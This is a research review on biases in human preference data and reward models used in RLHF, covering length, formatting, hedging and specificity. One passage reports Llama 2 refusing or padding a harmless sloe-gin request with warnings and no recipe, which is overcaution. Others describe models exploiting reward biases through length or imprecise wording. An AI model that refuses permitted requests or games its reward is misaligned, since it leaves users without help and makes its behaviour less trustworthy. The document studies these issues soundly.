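If the prompt says "I have bad knees. How should I get fit?", the reward model can take the knees into account. Raters who judge on behalf of this user should all prefer the swimming plan, which then wins every comparison and averages 1, while the generic answer still averages 0.67. A prompt from a marathon runner would produce a different ranking, and a single reward model could learn both rankings.

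*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how details about the user or the request affect people's judgments. The researchers collected 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to evaluate language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of these as needing more information. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends partly on whether the user has high blood pressure. Language models also made up the missing details, written as follow-up questions with answers. The researchers gave these either to the raters alone or to both the raters and the models being compared.

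With the details, raters agreed with one another more often. The largest increase, and the only statistically significant one among the human raters, was from 66% to 75% in comparisons between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Raters also cited surface features such as style and tone less often in their written reasons. Without the details, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the raters and the models had the details, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Gemini stayed ahead when only the raters had the details, which suggests that the reversal came mostly from how well each model used the details.

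The experiment by Malaviya and colleagues supports only part of the explanation, because they did not measure whether the winning answers were more specific. Details about the user help only if raters disagree because they lack those details. Raters who know about the user's bad knees may still differ over whether they want a weekly schedule or a single paragraph, and a compromise could win. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that people wanted certain behavior only on request or only for certain ages, and raters cannot express such conditions by choosing between two answers.

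### Ratings that reflect no stable preference

Both explanations so far assume that raters know what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer the same question differently months later. People also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

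Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" an 87 and later a 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. If so, even one person may not value neutrality consistently.

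Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. These percentages cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they are not estimates for preference data in general. The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts, some of which differed in meaning. Raters in both datasets also scored items one at a time, and choosing between two answers side by side may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

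Random ratings would weaken the advantage of generic answers. If half of the choices in the example with three equal groups were coin flips, the generic answer's average would fall from 0.67 to 0.58, and its lead in score would shrink by about half. Inconsistent ratings matter more when they lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters rated harm about 13 points lower than the others, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has shown a similar lean toward vague answers, but raters without a firm opinion may go by a smooth, agreeable tone because it is easy to notice.

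### Prompts with several good answers

Forcing raters to choose between two answers can also hide that they liked both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. One answer dates it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Both answers are specific and defensible, but the rater has to pick one over the other.

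To see how common this is, they asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as language, religion and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. Participants accepted more than one of the three answers 70% of the time. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had approval from a majority of the three participants. The answers in position C came first on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73. However, 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the number of first places depends partly on how the researchers broke ties.

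Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval, so the 79% figure shows that participants were easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed on which answers were good. Their written reasons are better evidence that some of the losing answers had merit. For instance, one participant group's second choice explained a village proverb as a friendly invitation rather than an insult.

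Chua and colleagues want training to preserve the whole set of acceptable answers, but simply replacing choices with acceptance votes could make answers more generic. In the fitness example, every rater might accept the advice to find an activity they enjoy, while only a third accept the swimming plan. A forced choice at least records that people with bad knees prefer the swimming plan.

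## Length: more words or more information

When two answers both seem acceptable, raters often pick the longer one. We can't infer much about vagueness from this, because another 50 words in the answer about joining a startup could be a plan for paying the rent if the company closed, or a reminder that change is hard and everyone's path is different.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate information from padding. They had GPT-4 answer the same prompts in several styles, and an AI judge compared each version with GPT-4's ordinary answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times lost more often than it won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details, so length alone was not enough to win this judge's preference. They did not test answers made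 up of relevant truisms, such as "exercise supports health," which are easier to mistake for information than repetition is.

### The 2023 finding

The best-known evidence that preference training rewards length comes from *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained Llama-7B, a small early model, on three datasets. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD contains artificial preferences, made by prompting a language model to write a better and a worse reply. Training lengthened the model's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, and by less on the other two.

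Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so length didn't explain about 2% of the gain. That unexplained share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, the unexplained share on WebGPT was 15%.

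Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained on the usual reward. The length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so training on length had evidently changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to fill the space.

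The raters modestly preferred longer answers. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs in their training data, and their high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. The models seem to have exaggerated a weak pattern because it was easy to learn.

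On Stack, it worked well to remove preference pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favored longer answers after the same treatment.

### Later studies disagree on the size and direction

In some preference data, the chosen and rejected answers barely differ in length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset with about 169,000 pairs. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. The samples printed in the paper include the whole conversation, most of which the two versions share, so the answers may be much shorter than these averages. The shared text doesn't affect the gap of 16 characters, or about three words.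 Most pairs also differed little in length, so the small average gap isn't mainly the result of large gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

Reward models need not favor length strongly either. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. All of the answers were already around 5,000 characters long, so extra length may have added little.

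The effect looks much larger on Showdown, a leaderboard that collects people's choices during ordinary chatbot conversations. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But that is a large gap in length, and these raw rates don't account for the possibility that better models write longer answers.

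Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, made that allowance with more than 127,000 votes from compar:IA, a French government website where the public compares anonymous chatbots. They also adjusted for formatting and wording. After these adjustments, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other, a typical gap, had 8.3% higher odds of winning. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the longer one would win 52% of the time.

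People can put some of their preference for longer answers into words. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for brevity in their other conversations gave length less weight. But the 24% combines requests for length with requests for detail, so we can't tell how many people would have been happy with more words alone.

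Longer answers can also be preferred without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer but tended to score lower on the qualities most important for safety.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier correct answer. The wordier answers averaged 477 words, and the ordinary correct ones 171. Wordiness should not affect how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. The oldest model performed at chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for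 length, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Training on their scores could therefore make answers too short, leaving less room for detail.

### Headings, lists and bold text

Long answers tend to have more formatting, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed the odds of winning, first alone and then with more of the other features in the calculation:

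| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and wording too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |

Answers with lists seem to win mostly because of other features that accompany the lists, while bold text keeps a clear advantage. Reward models can acquire similar biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers those toward paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in an answer that opens with "Sure!"

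None of these features indicates whether an answer is specific. Bold headings can introduce specific figures or truisms. Vocabulary variety, which raised the odds of winning by 16.8% in the French votes and was almost unrelated to length, doesn't indicate specificity either. An answer may use more varied words because it covers more facts, but vague phrases like "supports health, enhances well-being and promotes vitality" are also varied.

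### Taking length out of a comparison

The usual correction estimates how strongly length affects the judge's choices, then calculates what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit a formula that can be written as

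P(model wins) = σ(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + t)

Here m is the model's advantage over the baseline, d is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. φ measures how much the judge's choice depends on length, and t adjusts for the prompt. The function tanh levels off, so lengthening an already very long answer has little effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is −0.4, φ is 0.8, t is 0 and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation:

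- With the length term: −0.4 + 0.8 × tanh(1) = −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21, and σ(0.21) = 55%.
- With the length term set to zero: σ(−0.4) = 40%.

The model would win slightly more than half of such comparisons with the answers at their actual lengths, but would lose most of them if the answers were equally long. The length-controlled win rate is this equal-length win rate averaged over all prompts.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena users may still be influenced by length themselves.

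*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) explains Chatbot Arena's own correction, called style control. The method adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula that ranks the models. It measures each difference relative to the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large gap and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and the largest for formatting was 0.031. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win σ(0.249) = 56% of the time. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

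Other leaderboards have extended the method. Scale AI also controls for loading time, because its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emojis and emotional tone.

Style control changes rankings but may not improve them. In the French data, a full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the corrected ranking with outside tests and found no evidence that it measured ability better than the original. They recommend publishing both rankings.

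### Giving length its own reward

Correcting a leaderboard for length doesn't change the reward used in training. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other to correlate with it as little as possible. Their sum is trained on preference data to predict raters' choices. The developers then discard the length output and train the language model on the other. This gave a better trade-off between an answer's quality score and its length with two reinforcement learning algorithms.

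Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model instead. They find the pattern in its internal activity that best distinguishes wordy correct answers from concise ones, then subtract that pattern before the model computes a score. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each math problem, the correction raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On everyday prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04.

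### What the corrections can hide

All these methods assume that any part of a preference that tracks length is undeserved. Suppose raters ignore length and value each checkable detail at 0.3 points, and each detail takes 40 words. A model that gives five details in 200 words will then beat a rival that gives two in 80 words σ(3 × 0.3) = 71% of the time. A regression that includes length but not detail will attribute the whole advantage to the extra 120 words. Setting the length term to zero then makes the models look equal, even though the first gave three more true details. The regression would produce the same numbers if the extra words were padding that raters mistook for substance, but in that case the correction would be right.

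LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Detail and length don't always increase together, and some of the benefit of detail may remain after the correction for length. When Dubois and colleagues told Claude 2.1 to give as much detail as possible, its length-controlled win rate still rose from 25.3% to 30.3%. The added detail may have had value beyond its length, or the correction may not have removed the whole effect of length.

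Another approach, used by Hu and colleagues, is to compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. Models trained with direct preference optimization still did better than their untrained versions, though by less than in ordinary comparisons. Preference training had therefore improved something besides length that the judge valued. But a judge comparing two 200-word answers may still prefer ten truisms to three developed claims, and matching lengths can't show which the judge rewarded.

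Penalizing length during training can also make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell by a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often correct on open-ended trivia questions. Training on the same reward without the penalty produced neither the added confidence nor the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure specificity, but a correction that pushes a model toward overconfidence could also push it toward other easy ways to score well with the reward model.

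They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this kind of shift, even for someone who knows the true quality of every answer. A developer has to examine what the model writes after training and track several properties at once. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction removed one bias without creating another.

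## Hedging: raters and reward models usually punish it

Most of the evidence suggests that hedges such as "I think" and "probably" make an answer less likely to win, whereas they should help if preference training favored noncommittal answers in general. Raters tend to choose answers without hedges, and reward models often penalize a hedge so heavily that a confident wrong answer beats a hedged right one.

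### Raters lean against hedges

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT and HH-RLHF, for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain." Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, raters chose texts with a hedge about 47% of the time. Raters did not favor emphasis either. Emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%), and raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

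These counts can't show that raters objected to the hedges themselves, because hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts to express their certainty, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models added without being prompted to, and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Raters who can't check the answers are therefore more likely to choose correctly by picking the unhedged one, and those who can check may be rejecting the mistake rather than the hedge.

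Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They told the models to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way," and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer was. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

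| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims, whereas the crowdworkers found the most errors there. The researchers' percentages are rough, since each row covers only about 60 answers. Even allowing for that, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

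Cautious answers also got the lowest quality scores, and assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 across the answers. Some of this may be due to content rather than tone. For the cautious answers, models were instructed to act as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and one model, asked for a sloe gin recipe, offered to explain ordinary gin instead.

Raters are less likely to notice a mistake when it is worded assertively. In the earlier model of a single rater, this favors specific claims, whether true or invented. Raters who trust a confident tone could therefore push a language model away from vague answers and toward specific false ones.

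Both studies used English text, and raters in other languages may have different expectations. A Japanese rater, for example, might find a hedge polite that an American rater would find evasive. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of the expressions of certainty or doubt that GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges. In Mandarin, 80% were emphatic, compared with 42% in English.

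### Reward models punish hedges harder

Zhou and colleagues also tested a small reward model trained on the same four datasets. They asked for countries' capitals and had the model score only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's," so that the correctness of the answer couldn't affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one should win more than 99% of the time, but the raters' choices in the datasets were close to even. The comparison is loose, because full answers differ in many ways besides a hedge, but the pattern resembles what happened with length, where a reward model turned a slight preference into a strong one.

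In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' choices. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then compared two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores. The bias was weaker without the instruction, so the instruction accounts for some of it.

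Fein and colleagues provide the most current evidence. They used the same five reward models as in their tests of length. Four were near the top of a public leaderboard in early 2026, and the fifth was the older DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The multiple-choice questions covered grade-school math, academic subjects, factual knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. For each question, the researchers wrote a right and a wrong answer, each in a plain and a hedged form. The plain form began "The answer is," and the hedged form began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is."

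They argue that a reward model capable of doing the task should rank the plain right answer first, the hedged right answer second, the hedged wrong answer third and the plain wrong answer last. But when the right answer was hedged, the reward models preferred it to the plain wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The last two columns of the table weight the four sets of questions equally.

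| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |

The middle column should be close to 100%, but three of the five reward models chose the confident wrong answer more often than the hedged right one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the leaderboard at the time, chose the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time on the math questions. The last column should also be close to 100%, since a warning makes a wrong answer less harmful, but the only result above 50% on any set of questions was AllenAI-Llama-8B's on factual knowledge, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

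Without the hedge, DeBERTa chose the right answer about half the time, as guessing would, so its accuracy fell only slightly because it had little to lose, not because it judged well. The better reward models lost more accuracy, and there is no indication that the problem is going away as reward models improve.

Fein and colleagues tested one hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", on questions with a single right answer. That hedge gives no probability and no reason for doubt. A reward model might score "about 70% likely, because the company has nine months of cash" differently, especially in an answer several paragraphs long. Fein and colleagues also developed a correction that removes most of the penalty.

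Some evidence suggests that this bias reaches trained models. Zhou and colleagues compared three related GPT-3 models and found that the two earlier ones used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the one trained with RLHF did the reverse. They saw the same reversal between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, although the chat versions had also learned from example answers. Leng and colleagues found that models gave a wider range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high scores after it. But higher confidence can be justified if accuracy also rises. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in 9 of 12 tests for their Llama model, but mostly widened a little for their Mistral model.

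### A confident sentence can still say nothing

Fein and colleagues' hedged and plain answers contain the same claim, so comparing them is a good test of hedging but can't show how a reward model scores vagueness. The advice to be true to your values and think about the long term contains no hedge, so it would escape every penalty described so far, and a reward model that penalizes "I think" could still score such truisms highly.

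A model can avoid commitment without saying that it is unsure, as Llama 2 did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Its developers had used a large amount of human preference data. Asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it cheerfully warned that doing so could be tricky, might be illegal in some places and might involve toxic ingredients. It then mentioned "many safe and legal alternatives" without naming any, and the published extract contains no recipe. Cohere's Command model, by contrast, gave quantities of gin, sloes and sugar. This is only one reply from Llama 2, which had also received a standing instruction that stressed safety, so preference training may not be the cause.

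Punishing hedges could even encourage vagueness, because a model that is unsure of a precise claim can make it vaguer instead of hedging it.

In the earlier example with invented scores for two claims about exercise, a rater who notices 75% of mistakes gives the specific claim −0.13 and the vague one 0.23. If the specific claim includes "probably" and the rater deducts only half as much for a hedged mistake, it scores 0.44 and beats the vague one, so the user gets a useful claim with a fair warning. But if the rater also deducts 0.3 because hedges are annoying, the hedged claim scores 0.14 and the vague claim wins. Nobody has tested whether real training works this way, and the result would depend on how many mistakes raters catch.

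*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses a related problem in training models to describe images. An AI judge compares the individual claims in captions, and "a red or orange car" is harder to fault than "a red car," so a model can protect its score by offering alternatives. To prevent this, the developers allow a certain number of such phrases and multiply the reward by about 0.905 for each one beyond that, so five extra phrases cut the reward by 39%. They call these phrases hedges, but "red or orange" states a less precise claim with full confidence. Their concern suggests that a judge who checks every claim can reward imprecision, even though reward models that score whole answers penalize "I'm not sure."

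### Contested topics

Raters don't agree on the correct answer to some questions. If someone asks whether cities should limit rents, a firm opinion will annoy the raters who disagree, while a refusal to discuss it will annoy nearly everyone who wanted help. An overview of the arguments avoids both problems, so we would most expect raters to prefer noncommittal answers on questions like this.

Whether raters favor an overview depends on whether they dislike a refusal or the opposing side's argument more. Suppose two equal camps compare four answers: an argument for rent limits, an argument against them, an overview and a refusal. Each camp ranks its own side's argument first and the overview second. If both camps prefer a refusal to the opposing argument, the overview wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, each argument wins half and the refusal wins a third. If they prefer the opposing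 argument to a refusal, the overview and the two arguments tie at two-thirds. The overview then has no advantage, and a slight majority for one side would make that side's argument the winner.

The available evidence is indirect. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and compared the results with overall quality scores from other crowdworkers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake did. This suggests raters strongly dislike refusals, but the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions, none of which call for a political opinion. The checklist also counted giving an opinion as an error, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't act like a person. Errors in this category appeared in under 1% of texts, too few to show whether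 they affected the quality scores. The inconsistent ratings of the neutral answer about Kanye West suggest that raters may not have settled views on neutral answers. Ratings of such answers may also differ between preference datasets.

A winning overview can be detailed or vague. A detailed one might report what happened to rents and construction in cities that limited rents, and say which findings economists dispute. A vague one might say that people feel strongly on both sides and that every city is different. The detailed overview is more useful, but one camp or the other might reject any of its facts. Vagueness therefore has an advantage on contested topics that it doesn't have in an explanation of how to make gin, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of overview.

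### When a hedge deserves to lose

"I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra" is worse than "Canberra." The answer is well known, and the hedge may lead the reader to check it unnecessarily. Raters and reward models are right to prefer the plain version, and Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking also places it above the hedged one.

How sure a model should be before it drops its doubts depends on the cost of a mistake. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects to score p − λ(1 − p) by answering. This is above zero when

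p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, which the paper suggests for homework help, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 100, suggested for medical diagnosis, it needs to be more than 99% sure. If λ is 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the model should always guess. This rule covers when to refuse, but a hedged answer still gives the reader the model's best guess. Hedging can therefore be worthwhile at confidence levels where refusing would withhold a good guess, provided the reader can check it.

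Readers use hedges to decide when to rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game about obscure capitals with an AI helper. Participants earned a point for relying on the helper when it was right, lost one for relying on it when it was wrong, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the helper hedged its wrong answers and was emphatic about its right ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. A rater who rejects every hedge would remove the information these participants used.

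Two further groups played against a less reliable Marvin, who gave five misleading signals in the first 20 rounds and accurate ones in the remaining 30. In the group where he hedged right answers, participants chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. In the group where he was emphatic about wrong answers, the figures were 76% and 86%. Needless hedging led to more mistakes at first, but the harm from false confidence lasted longer. Each group had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth to remove people who weren't trying, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

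Readers tend to rely on answers that have no hedge. In a separate test, participants saw only the opening of Marvin's reply and relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. *Wrong with Confidence* found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who takes a plain statement as a sign of certainty will often be misled.

Reward models mostly penalize hedging whether or not they can identify the right answer, which makes the penalty more of a problem. On the academic questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the right answer above the wrong one, it preferred the plain form of the right answer to the hedged form 99.7% of the time. On the questions where it got the ranking wrong, it still did so 98.6% of the time. The gap was larger for AllenAI-Llama-8B on factual knowledge questions, where the same preference fell from 84.6% to 23.5%. Fein and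 colleagues also attached the labels "low," "medium" and "high" confidence to right answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. The correlation between that label and whether the reward model had picked the right answer ranged from roughly 0 to 0.35.

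## Concrete and vague content in raters' and reward models' choices

Testing specificity, unlike testing hedging, requires changing the claim itself, which usually changes other things too. The best evidence on raters, an analysis of choices they had already made, suggests that they usually favor concrete content. The best evidence on reward models is an experiment with rewritten answers, in which the models leaned toward the vague ones.

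### Finding out what raters chose

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand which properties to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarizes data using a few features at a time, then learned to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair.

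At this stage the features had no names. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described how the answers differed, for example that one "uses emojis." Another language model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose values did not correlate with its judgments. They then estimated how each remaining feature was related to the raters' choices:

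P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

z is how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. β measures how much the feature matters when length stays the same, γ accounts for length, and α accounts for any tendency to pick A regardless of content. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is how many percentage points more often an answer should win when it shows more of the feature than the other answer, compared with when it shows less.

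This method can detect a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers to the exercise question are vague, the rater's choice doesn't show whether they prefer vagueness, and a reward model can't learn that from the pair. The way developers produce the answers therefore limits what a reward model can learn from raters. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers, which differ mostly in tone, style and whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment, a dataset with the same instructions to raters, a single language model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about one's mindset.

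### Raters mostly favor concrete content

The table shows the features most relevant to specificity in five of the datasets.

| Dataset | What the answer has more of | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions, not ethical or philosophical critique | +36 |
| | Actionable steps, not abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
| | "It depends on you," not a firm recommendation | +1 |
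| | Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −25 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice, not clarifying questions | +7 |
| | Specific suggestions, resources or targeted questions | +6 |
| | Uncertainty or deflection, not a direct, specific answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Generic emotional support, not actionable advice | +7 |
| | Concrete, actionable suggestions | −1 |
| | Definitive opinions, not uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
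| | Refusal to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Structured detail with examples and tools | +3 |
| | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement, not concrete guidance | +10 |
| | A definitive answer | +8 |
| | No measurements, exact data or links | +7 |
| | Concrete, actionable advice | 0 |

Only 76 of the 125 features in these datasets had a statistically significant effect, so the smallest numbers may be due to chance.

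The largest effect, 36 points for concrete suggestions, probably overstates how much raters value specificity. The losing answers tended to turn a practical question into an ethical or philosophical one, so raters may have rejected them for missing the point. Answers that emphasized sustainability did almost as badly (−34 points), although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political center or left. For instance, one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and rejected an answer that recommended renting clothes or buying them secondhand, which is concrete advice but not what the person had asked for.

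The 17-point advantage for actionable steps is better evidence, because both kinds of answer give advice. Some raters also named practicality as their reason. One praised the "helpful and practical tips" in an answer that listed three airports and several price-comparison sites for flying to the Italian Riviera. Across 5,000 pairs, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

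The Community Alignment raters also largely agreed with one another about concreteness. Movva and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.39 for concrete suggestions, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across raters. If raters' preferences follow a bell curve, as the estimate assumes, only about 4% of raters prefer answers without concrete suggestions. Raters disagreed far more about formatting, with 18% preferring paragraphs to lists. Raters who all like concrete advice could still disagree about which advice they want, as in the earlier fitness example, where a generic answer won because every group wanted a different plan. But these results give no sign that a large group prefers abstraction for its own sake.

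Making an answer depend on the user's circumstances had almost no effect, which is surprising if raters reward answers that suit everyone. But this feature includes both precise and evasive conditions. For example, one such answer said that most jobs required intermediate language skills, while senior and research jobs might require an advanced level. The rater preferred it to a rival that seemed "too strict." An answer that only said requirements vary could have the same feature without being useful.

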